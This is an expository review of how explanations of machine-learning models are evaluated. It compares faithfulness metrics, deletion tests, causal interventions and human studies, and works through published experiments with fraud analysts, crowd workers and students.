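# Human studies, faithfulness metrics and causal interventions as tests of AI explanations

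## What it means for an explanation of a model to work

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The largest models, neural networks, contain millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why the network refused a loan or called a film review favourable. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to explain such decisions. It includes researchers in machine learning and in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems, and they disagree about how to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Some test whether people do better with the explanation than without it. Others delete the inputs that the explanation names, or alter the internal parts that it names, and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

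### Four kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, a score for its importance to one output. The scores can come from replacing one feature at a time and recording the change in output, or from fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. Creditors in the United States must give a similar kind of explanation when they refuse a loan, in a notice listing the "principal reasons", such as a short credit history or high balances on existing cards. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reports that researchers have proposed explanation algorithms for writing this notice when a model made the decision. Scores for single words do not show how the words relate to each other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*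 (Sun, 2026) describes a model that checks a claim against a passage of evidence. An attribution can mark the name "Rodney" as important, but it cannot show that the match between "Rodney" in the claim and "Rodney" in the evidence is what mattered.

Written reasons are explanations in ordinary sentences. For example, a chatbot asked whether a rumour is true might answer "no" and add that the photograph dates from an earlier year. Chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps that a language model writes out before its answer, is similar. Such text reads well but may not describe the computation behind the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models favours reasons that sound right over reasons that describe the model accurately.

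The other two kinds come from mechanistic interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour through its internal representations and computations. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections claimed to carry out a particular behaviour. For example, if a phone keyboard suggests "are" after "the keys on the table", a circuit explanation might name a few components that carry the information that "keys" is plural past the word "table" to the point where the network picks a verb. This is a causal claim. In the terms of *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), the component, path or circuit "causally supports a behavior" of the network.

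An explanation can be as small as a label for one feature inside a model. Researchers often find such features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that represents the model's activations (the values it computes while processing an input) using a few features from a large learned set. A person or another model then looks at what activates a feature and names it. In "Golden Gate Claude", a public demonstration in 2024, the AI company Anthropic strengthened a feature labelled as the Golden Gate Bridge, and its chatbot began to bring the bridge into its answers. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) classes this as a qualitative demonstration, without systematic measurement or comparison with other methods.

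### Faithfulness, plausibility and utility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Researchers describe it in similar but not equivalent ways. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on language-processing models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) refer to the model's "true reasoning process", while Shanklin and colleagues refer to its behaviour for a particular input. The difference matters because a list of important words may match how the output responds to changes in the input without showing how the model computes that output.

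Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a shared requirement but that its usual definition is incomplete. To measure it, researchers must still decide what the explanation claims about the model, which altered inputs bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. These decisions affect how explanations are ranked. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of three published measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation loses information by simplifying, so for some inputs it will differ from what the model did. They therefore ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs, and they think a search for strictly faithful explanations will fail.

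Plausibility is how convincing or sensible an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Researchers measure it by asking people, or by checking whether the words a model highlights resemble those that human annotators marked, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes. An implausible explanation can still be useful if it is faithful, because *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (Pinto and Paquette, 2024) treats such cases as evidence of a fault in the system. For example, something is probably wrong with a teaching system if a faithful explanation shows that it judged a pupil disengaged because the pupil did well on a problem.

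Utility is how much better people do a stated task with the explanation than without it. It is defined only for a particular task, since the same attribution might help a developer find a bug but be no use to an applicant whose loan the bank refused.

Sun treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as complementary dimensions of quality. An explanation can do well on one and badly on the others. Suppose a model sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and an editor wants to overrule it whenever it errs. A printout of every learned number in the model and every calculation that led to the verdict would be completely faithful, but the editor would find it neither convincing nor helpful. A fluent sentence from a text generator that learned from reasons people gave for their own verdicts would be plausible, but neither useful nor faithful. It would sound sensible whether the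 verdict was right or wrong, so the editor would catch no more errors than before, and nothing would tie it to the model's computation.

To illustrate how an explanation can be useful without being faithful, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains each verdict with a heat map over the words of the text. The map marks random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking maps and do better at their task, although no map reflects how the model decided. The content words still make some of these maps look plausible, but the maps could be useful without that. Suppose the system marked commas when the model was right and full stops when it was wrong. Neither is a plausible reason for a verdict on a film, but a user who noticed the pattern would know when to overrule the model. A real system would not know when the model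 errs, and Jacovi and Goldberg concede that their scenario is extreme. They reply that any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' performance to some degree.

So better performance at a task does not establish that an explanation is faithful, nor does faithfulness establish that it is useful. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, gives the example of counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to a different decision. If that change is being younger, the explanation may describe the model perfectly and still be useless to the person who receives it.

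How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. Pinto and Paquette go further and hold that no explanation is useful unless it meets some minimum level of faithfulness. The comma system is a counterexample if "useful" means improving accuracy at spotting errors, but their claim looks right if it means making it possible to repair the model or contest its decision, since nobody can do either with commas. Moshkovitz and colleagues also consider faithfulness necessary in most cases, with an exception for users who only want to know whether to rely on a particular output.

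### Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation

Later surveys sort tests of explanations using vocabulary from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Doshi-Velez and Kim saw that researchers tended either to show that a system was useful in some application and conclude that it was interpretable, or to declare a class of models interpretable and then build the best model in that class. Both habits, they wrote, rested largely on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". That was reasonable as a first check, but it gave no way to compare two supposedly interpretable models or to tell whether a doctor and a loan officer need the same kind of explanation.

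Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and they do not think every system needs it. Software that sorts letters by postal code can work without explanations, because either its errors do little harm or people have tested it long enough to trust it. They argue that the need arises when the problem is incompletely specified, so that no available score captures everything the system's owners care about. They distinguish this from ordinary uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it, whereas incompleteness leaves a bias that nobody has quantified.

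In each of their examples, an explanation gives a person the chance to notice what the specification left out. A scientist wants knowledge but has no complete definition of it. Engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail. A lender wants a fair model, but fairness may be too abstract to encode in full, and there may be biases nobody anticipated. A clinical system may aim to control cholesterol but ignore whether patients will keep taking the drug. Two well-defined aims, such as privacy and accuracy, may conflict in ways that people have to settle case by case.

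From this follows the central place of people in their taxonomy, which has three levels.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real people doing real tasks. For example, doctors use a diagnostic system to diagnose patients, or researchers measure how well students do on a later test after getting homework hints from a system. Experts may also do a shorter or partial version of the task. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for a demanding baseline, the extent to which human-written explanations help other people do the same task. They regard this kind of evaluation as strong evidence because it directly tests what the system is for, and they acknowledge that it is expensive.

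Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task. Lay participants can take the place of doctors, which makes the studies cheaper and larger, and the experimenter can control one factor at a time, such as time pressure. The difficulty is to judge an explanation with no real goal in view. They suggest three tasks:

- In binary forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one.
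- In forward simulation, participants see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. The right answer is whatever the model does, even where the model is wrong.
- In counterfactual simulation, participants see an explanation, an input and an output, and say what would have to change for the model to give some other output.

With the film reviews, forced choice would ask people which of two sets of highlighted words they prefer. Pinto and Paquette note that this comes close to measuring plausibility but does not measure faithfulness. Forward simulation would ask people to guess how the model classifies a review, and counterfactual simulation would ask them to edit a review until the classification changes. In both simulation tasks, unlike in forced choice, participants can be wrong, because their responses are checked against the model's output.

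Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human participants. Researchers instead use "some formal definition of interpretability as a proxy for explanation quality" and optimise for it. One such proxy is sparsity. A model that uses five features should be easier to follow than one that uses five hundred. Another is whether the model belongs to a class that many researchers already regard as interpretable, such as decision trees, which produce an output through a series of yes-or-no questions.

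They consider such tests most appropriate once someone has validated the class of models or the proxy, for example through human-grounded experiments, and they repeat this condition with each example. A claim that a new method produces sparser models, for instance, depends on someone having already shown that sparsity helps people. They allow exceptions when a method is not yet mature or when experiments on people would be unethical. They also ask that the evaluation match the claim, so a paper about a particular application should test its explanations in that application or in a closely related human experiment.

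The three levels were supposed to inform one another, and the plan was to link them with a large matrix. Each row is a real task, each column is a method of explanation, and each cell records how well people did that task with that method. One cell might record how well doctors identified pneumonia patients under thirty in the United States when given a decision tree of depth less than 4. With enough cells filled, researchers could use a statistical technique called matrix factorisation to look for a small number of hidden factors that explain the results, much as a film service infers taste from ratings. Tasks with similar factors would need similar explanations, so a developer facing a new task could predict which methods are worth trying.

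Doshi-Velez and Kim guessed what the factors would be. For the task, they listed whether the user wants to understand one decision or the whole model, which part of the problem is incomplete and how badly, how much time the user has, and how expert the user is. For the method, they listed the basic units of the explanation (such as raw features or typical examples), how many units there are, how they combine, and how the explanation conveys uncertainty. Cheap human-grounded experiments could test these guesses one by one. Filling the matrix would be expensive because every cell needs a study in a real application, and they called for shared collections of real tasks with experts hired to take part.

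Nine years later, the links between the levels are still mostly missing. Moshkovitz and colleagues find that researchers treat theoretical guarantees, automated metrics and human studies as "distinct silos", and often improve an automated score without checking whether it tracks usefulness in any application. They propose something close to the 2017 condition, that researchers should treat properties such as sparsity or stability as hypotheses and confirm them for each task before relying on them.

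### How "functionally-grounded" came to mean faithful

In the 2017 paper, a functionally-grounded score is a proxy for human understanding. Sparsity is worth measuring only because sparser explanations are supposed to be easier for people to understand. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) use the same three terms, which they credit to Doshi-Velez and Kim, in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of explanation methods for language-processing networks. In their definition, though, functionally-grounded evaluation "checks how well the explanation reflects the model", and they add that this is more commonly called faithfulness.

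The levels originally described how far people take part in an evaluation, but the survey by Madsen and colleagues uses two of them as names for qualities of the explanation. It describes a trade-off in which more abstract explanations are easier to understand, and so more human-grounded, but may reflect the model less, and so be less functionally-grounded. This trade-off would be very odd under the original meaning, in which a functionally-grounded measure stands in for human understanding, because a measure that falls as understanding rises is a bad stand-in for it.

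Marcinkevičs and Vogt's *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) shows the shift under way. It repeats the 2017 definition, including the formal proxy, then illustrates it with an experiment that masked the parts of an image that attribution methods had ranked as important and measured how far the model's accuracy fell. This deletion test measures how well the explanation matches the model, not whether anyone could follow the explanation. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) applies the label directly to faithfulness evaluations and keeps studies of usefulness separate. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) combines the two uses, with metrics that are proxies for the same aims as human studies but can also score an explanation's fidelity to the model.

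The older sense is still in use. Pinto and Paquette hold that functionally-grounded evaluation can hardly support claims about intelligibility or faithfulness, and that it may measure only stability well, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations. A year later, in *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors* (2025), they still counted sparsity and simplicity as proxies for intelligibility. Moshkovitz and colleagues list sparsity and faithfulness scores under the same heading.

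Deletion tests therefore belong to a category created for another purpose. Madsen and colleagues' later definition would also cover activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes this technique as overwriting some activations in one run of a model with activations saved from a run on another input, and observing the effect on the output. Activation patching fits the definition because it involves no participants and tests a claim about the model, though nothing in the 2017 paper anticipates it.

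In practice, this undermines the condition about validation. A human experiment can show whether sparsity helps people, which is the purpose of sparsity, but it cannot show in the same way whether a deletion test measures faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need one. A deletion test must instead be validated against some independent knowledge of what the model computes. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) also found that faithfulness scores predict usefulness poorly, yet a good "functionally-grounded" result can lead readers to assume that the explanation will help someone.

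Forward simulation has also shifted from a test of people's understanding towards a test of faithfulness. Pinto and Paquette call it a very direct measurement of faithfulness, arguing that participants could not predict the model from an explanation that misdescribed it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model on related inputs. This view has some merit, but participants may score poorly either because the explanation is false or because they could not follow it. A good score also does not show that the explanation describes the model's internal steps, since many different computations can produce the same outputs.

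Tests of AI explanations use three standards, which differ in what the experimenter does. By the human standard, an explanation works if people do a stated task better with it than without it. By the deletion standard, it works if removing the inputs it ranks highest greatly changes the model's output. By the intervention standard, it works if changing the internal parts it names changes the model's behaviour as the explanation predicts.

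## Judging explanations by what people can do with them

Under the human standard, a good explanation helps someone do a task. If a fraud analyst deciding whether to block payments makes the same decisions at the same speed with an explanation as without it, the explanation has not helped her, however accurately it describes the model. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) argue that when people make decisions with a model's help, properties such as fidelity reveal little about the benefit of an explanation in a particular application. They also argue that developers who choose explanations without testing that benefit may pick one that makes decisions worse.

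Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, add that nobody can observe interpretability directly. A designer can reduce the number of features a model uses or display its formula, and a researcher can then measure whether people predict the model's output better or catch more of its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues hold that these measurements, rather than the designer's intuition, should decide what counts as interpretable.

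### How to isolate the effect of an explanation

Suppose a travel website has a model that detects fake hotel reviews, and its moderators make the final decision. To test whether explanations help them, an experimenter needs reviews whose true status is known, moderators (or people much like them), and four arms:

- No AI: participants see only the review.
- AI alone: they also see the model's verdict.
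- AI with explanation: they see the verdict and the words that an attribution method ranks as important.
- AI with placebo explanation: they see the verdict and randomly chosen words, highlighted in the same way.

The utility of the explanation is a difference between two of these arms:

utility = accuracy with verdict and explanation − accuracy with verdict alone

Suppose participants are right 60% of the time with no AI, 70% with the verdict alone, 74% with the explanation and 73% with the placebo. The explanation's utility is 4 points, its gain over the verdict alone. Comparing the explanation arm only with the no-AI arm would give a gain of 14 points, but 10 of those come from the verdict. The placebo also adds 3 points over the verdict alone, perhaps because highlighted words make people read more slowly, so the choice of words accounts for only 1 point of the explanation's utility.

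Some published studies have no arm in which people see the AI's output without an explanation. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which five anaesthesiologists tried to predict dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery. They did better with a system that gave a risk estimate and an explanation than with their own knowledge alone. No arm gave them the estimate without the explanation, so the experiment provides no evidence that the explanation helped.

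The experimenter also has to assign people or reviews to arms at random and collect enough judgements. With 100 independent judgements per arm and accuracy near 70%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two arms is about 13 points, which is too large to reliably detect a utility of 4 points.

### Four outcomes that can disagree

Researchers measure more than accuracy. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey by Rong and colleagues, sorts 97 papers with user studies by whether they measured trust, understanding, usability or the joint performance of person and model. Measuring one of these may provide little evidence about the others.

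Decision accuracy, unlike forward simulation, compares a participant's answer with the truth, so someone who repeats the model's mistake gets no credit. Amarasinghe and colleagues doubt that forward simulation is necessary or sufficient for helping people decide, since hardly anyone has to predict a model's output at work. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which performance on forward simulation did not predict how well explanations helped people with the actual decision task.

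Appropriate reliance means accepting the model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Two people can be equally accurate but differ in how appropriately they rely on the model. If the model is right about 80 of 100 reviews, a moderator who accepts every verdict gets 80 right but catches none of the model's errors. A colleague who accepts 70 of the correct verdicts and rejects 10 of the wrong ones also gets 80 right, but catches half of the errors. An explanation may simply make people more compliant. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that a study by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants found that explanations made people more likely to accept the model's decisions, including incorrect ones.

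The blog post *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023) calls the usual definition of appropriate reliance incoherent. One problem is that the definition depends on hindsight. A moderator who follows a verdict that is 95% likely to be right has acted sensibly, but her decision counts as inappropriate reliance in the one case out of twenty where the model is wrong.

Self-reported satisfaction covers whether people like the explanation, trust it or feel that it helped. It is the easiest outcome to collect, but it predicted performance poorly in the experiments below.

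### Which explanations help people predict a model

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation on two models. One model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The explanations were:

- LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input and lists the most important features with their weights.
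- Anchor, which gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model will very probably repeat its prediction.
- Prototype, which points to a similar known case. It is a model in its own right that also produces explanations.
- Decision Boundary, which shows a series of edits that changes the output.
- Composite, which combines the other four.

Hase and Bansal noticed that in forward simulation, an explanation of the test input can reveal the answer, as LIME does by displaying the model's predicted probability. They therefore explained one set of inputs and tested people on another. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In a second test, a variant of counterfactual simulation,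 participants saw an edit generated by the researchers instead of devising their own. They predicted its effect on the output, first without an explanation of the original input and then with one.

They also balanced the inputs so that the model was wrong as often as it was right. On ordinary data, the two models were correct about 81% and 83% of the time, so a participant who ignored the model and gave the true answer would have matched it about four times out of five. On balanced data, the same strategy would have matched it only half the time.

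In Hase and Bansal's study, 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics completed 39 tests and gave 2,166 responses. Before seeing explanations, they correctly predicted the text model's outputs about 63% of the time and the income model's about 71% of the time. LIME raised accuracy on the income model by 11.3 percentage points (±8.8), and Prototype raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points (±8.6). No other improvement was statistically significant. On film reviews, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 3.8.

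In one failed case, the model had rated "a bittersweet film" positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that prediction. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", among other changes. The rule did not cover reviews without "bittersweet", so participants could not use it to tell that the prediction had flipped. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct.

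Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Composite was among the best rated, but on the income model it improved accuracy by just 0.3 points. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more correct predictions. For film reviews, they estimated that accuracy with explanations rated 5 was between 2.9 points lower and 5.2 points higher than with those rated 4.

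These results are weaker evidence against explanations than they appear. Most margins of error are around 10 points, so the experiment may have been too small to detect useful effects from several methods. The two positive results are also uncertain. Hase and Bansal report twenty such comparisons, many of which reuse the same responses, and at the usual 5% threshold about one in twenty will look significant by chance. No group repeated the test without explanations, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

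### A transparent model whose mistakes were harder to catch

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear regression, a model that multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. Some used a model with two features (bathrooms and floor area), and others used one with eight. Half of each group saw the multipliers, and the other half saw the model as a black box. All four resulting groups saw the same apartments and, after rounding, the same predictions, so any difference between them had to come from how the model was presented. A fifth group priced the same apartments without a model.

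Participants guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve apartments, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The first ten apartments were ordinary, but the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced those two far too high.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the transparent two-feature model predicted its output best, as the researchers had expected. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box followed theirs. Following the model more closely would have helped them, because it was more accurate than they were. On the strangest apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who saw a transparent model stayed closer to its inflated price than those who saw a black box. A second experiment,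 with 750 new participants and prices closer to the national median, gave much the same results.

The later experiments suggest that information overload was the cause. In the third, participants estimated every price before they heard about the model, and those with a transparent model then corrected its mistakes better than those in the first two experiments. The fourth added a note to some screens saying that the apartment was unusual, which essentially eliminated the disadvantage of transparency. Apparently the multipliers had drawn people's attention away from the unusual number of bathrooms.

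The same change to the display improved forward simulation and made error detection worse. A researcher who had measured only forward simulation would have recommended the change. However, the finding about errors depends mainly on one invented apartment, used in each experiment, and on lay participants who earned a flat fee regardless of accuracy. It shows that transparency can make a mistake harder to notice, but not how often this happens to professionals.

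### What a placebo explanation reveals

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) reports an experiment with 796 Mechanical Turk participants that included a placebo arm. Each participant saw explanations of two models that priced Airbnb listings and judged which would be more accurate in practice. The researchers had trained one model on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, then tested both in New York, where the Los Angeles model did worse. The explanations were bar charts of feature importance from ridge regression, lasso regression (two simple linear models) or SHAP, which divides a model's output among its features. In the placebo arm, the importances were random numbers.

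Random importances contain no information about the models, so the placebo group, which saw them, should be right half the time. Its members were right 49.5% of the time with 19 numeric features, and 60.2% of the time when the data also included eight extra features, most of them categories coded as zeros and ones. Dinu and colleagues suspect that the participants who saw the extra features picked the model with the lower error on the example shown, although the instructions warned against it. That rule gives the right answer for six of the ten examples with the extra features and five of the ten without them.

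With the extra features, SHAP scored 69.5%, almost 20 points above chance but only about 9 above the placebo. Without them, it was only 3 points ahead of the placebo. Ridge regression was 5.6 points ahead of the placebo without the extra features and 13.5 points behind with them, so the ranking of the methods depended on the data set. Dinu and colleagues conclude that the explanations were marginally useful and sometimes made decisions worse.

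The comparison is imperfect because the ridge and lasso explanations display the model's own coefficients, so these arms differed in the model as well as in the explanation. Dinu and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured only whether novices can use ranked features to pick the more accurate of two models. Few end users face that task, though developers do.

### Two studies with the same fraud analysts

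Jesus and colleagues tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts. An online retailer's model scored each payment for risk of fraud. The retailer's system automatically approved low-risk payments and rejected high-risk ones, and analysts reviewed the rest. In the study, the three analysts reviewed 200 payments with the transaction data alone, 200 with the model's score as well, and then 300 with each of three explanations of the score: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed six features, coloured green if they lowered the risk and red if they raised it.

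The score made the analysts faster but reduced their accuracy from 62.0% to 51.0%. Adding explanations raised it to between 56.5% and 59.7%. SHAP's utility under the formula was 8.7 points, but the analysts were still more accurate with neither the score nor an explanation. Jesus and colleagues report that the gain from explanations was not statistically significant, although Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as significant.

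Amarasinghe and colleagues, including several of the original researchers, repeated the study with the same analysts and model but made the setup more like the analysts' real work. They used the true fraud rate among reviewed payments, 15%, whereas Jesus and colleagues had selected payments so that half were fraudulent. They also let analysts escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they normally can, and raised the sample to 500 payments per arm. Finally, they added two placebo explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

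The redesign also replaced accuracy as the main measure of correct decisions, because accuracy treats all errors as equal. With 15% fraud, an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time and would catch no fraud at all. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead calculated percent dollar regret, the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned:

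percent dollar regret = (losses from missed fraud + losses from blocked customers) ÷ revenue from approving every legitimate payment

After consulting the analysts, they set the cost of missing a fraud at three times the payment. They valued a legitimate customer at four times the payment, once for the sale and three times for future business. A blocked customer has a 50% chance of not completing the sale and a 10% chance of never returning, so the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the payment. For a $100 payment, a missed fraud costs $300 and a blocked customer costs $80. If all payments were the same size, approving everything would give a regret of about 13%, worse than any arm in the experiment.

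| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, Jesus and colleagues | Seconds per decision, Jesus and colleagues | Accuracy, Amarasinghe and colleagues | Seconds per decision, Amarasinghe and colleagues | Dollar regret, Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
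| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

This time the score improved accuracy and saved almost 30 seconds per decision. The explanations made no significant difference to regret or accuracy, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. Placebo explanations led to about the same regret and accuracy as real ones. LIME had the highest accuracy but also the highest regret, because analysts who saw it blocked fewer legitimate customers but missed more fraud than those who saw only the score. These differences could be due to chance, but they illustrate how the choice of measure can reverse a ranking.

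The analysts felt that the explanations helped. They reported being sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME and 24% with the score alone, but they escalated payments about as often in both cases. They rated the information in the placebo arms much lower, so they could recognise a bad explanation, but their decisions were no worse when they were given one.

Explanations seemed to offset some of the harm done by the score in the first study, but in the second the score did no harm and explanations only slowed the analysts down. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial fraud rate may have misled the analysts, who would expect most payments to be legitimate. This is plausible, but the redesign changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

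The second study is better but also has weaknesses. It still had only three analysts, who worked through the arms in sequence, with SHAP first among the explanations and the placebos last. Amarasinghe and colleagues think the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations as they went, which would exaggerate the delay caused by SHAP. At a 15% fraud rate, 500 payments contain only about 75 frauds, too few to rule out a modest effect on the errors that cost the most. The analysts also had little time with each explanation and no feedback on their decisions, whereas they get both in their normal work.

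### Explanations in human-AI teams

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, to put different tasks on a common scale. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23).

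Vaccaro and colleagues then compared the results of experiments that gave people explanations with those that did not, and found no significant difference. They also found no significant difference for displaying the model's confidence. They suggest that researchers put less effort into explanations and confidence displays and more into how to divide work between people and AI.

That advice goes further than the evidence supports. The analysis required experiments to report results for people alone, AI alone and the two together, but not to compare AI with and without explanations. It therefore compares experiments that also differ in their tasks, participants and models, and it does not pool measurements of utility as defined above. Results varied widely between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues say they had too few studies to detect whether explanations help with some kinds of AI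 and not others. Their finding makes a large, general benefit unlikely, but an explanation designed for a particular task could still help.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that teams beat both members when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46) and fell short of the AI when it was better (g = −0.54). In one experiment they cite, which used the same set-up for several tasks, the AI alone was 73% accurate on fake hotel reviews, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. On photographs of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI. An explanation could raise accuracy on the hotel reviews by helping people know when to do that, but a list of important words may not help them.

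Reviews from 2025 emphasize the quality of the studies more than an average effect. *A Comprehensive Perspective* notes that Rong and colleagues found inconsistent results for trust, usability, understanding and team performance, and attributed these mainly to differences in method. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reports that many user studies omit basic facts about their participants, describe the procedure unclearly or do not specify what they measured.

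### Poor studies and the case for better ones

For their position paper *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) examined 607 papers with user studies. They found that most of the studies have serious gaps, including missing baselines and placebo explanations, poor reproducibility and no discussion of limitations. The participants and settings also tend to have little in common with the people and applications the explanations are meant for.

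Without a baseline, an explanation can get credit for the model's prediction, as in the study of anaesthesiologists. Without a placebo, Dinu and colleagues would have had no reason to doubt a score of 60%. Both omissions tend to make explanations look more useful than they are, so favourable results from such studies deserve more suspicion than unfavourable ones. Unrepresentative participants are harder to allow for, since a novice may gain more from an explanation than an expert or may be unable to use it at all. Even the well-controlled experiments by Hase and Bansal, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, and Dinu and colleagues relied on students or online workers.

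Pičulin and colleagues argue that researchers should improve human studies rather than abandon them for automated scores, which are cheap and repeatable. In their view, explainable AI exists to meet the needs of society, so user studies are key to showing whether a method has any value. They count the field's heavy reliance on functional evaluation as part of the problem, and they propose higher standards for user studies and more recognition for researchers who run good ones. Their reasoning is sound as far as it concerns utility. Automated scores do not measure whether people did better, so they cannot replace user studies, even though the results of badly run studies are doubtful.

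User studies are hard to run because they take time and experts can be scarce. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes as time-consuming the user studies in which its researchers tested popular methods on real uses and found no improvement in decisions. The three analysts in the fraud studies were the partner organisation's entire staff for that work, so Amarasinghe and colleagues could not have recruited a fourth. The researchers could still add placebo arms, which required more of the analysts' time but no more analysts.

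## Judging explanations by deleting the inputs they name

Suppose a fraud model blocks a payment mainly because the customer ordered at three in the morning. An explanation that lists the hour first might seem silly to an analyst and fail to improve her accuracy, but it would be right about the model. Such an explanation can pass the deletion test, because the result depends only on how the model responds when the hour is removed.

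Jacovi and Goldberg argue against using people's opinions to judge faithfulness. Faithfulness concerns the model, so the evidence for it has to come from the model. Someone who rates an explanation can only compare it with her own idea of how a model ought to decide, which measures plausibility. They also object to using answers and annotations supplied by people. An explanation method should work on a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and a faithful account of a mistake may look nothing like the reasons a person would give. They reject user performance as a test too, because the heat maps in their hypothetical example improved it without being faithful. They make no exception for models whose designers call them inherently interpretable. Some researchers had treated attention weights, which control how much a language model draws on each word, as explanations until later work cast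 doubt on their faithfulness.

Under this argument, people's opinions of explanations can't test faithfulness, but some other human studies can. Jacovi and Goldberg list forward simulation among the existing tests of faithfulness because participants predict the model's output rather than judge the explanation.

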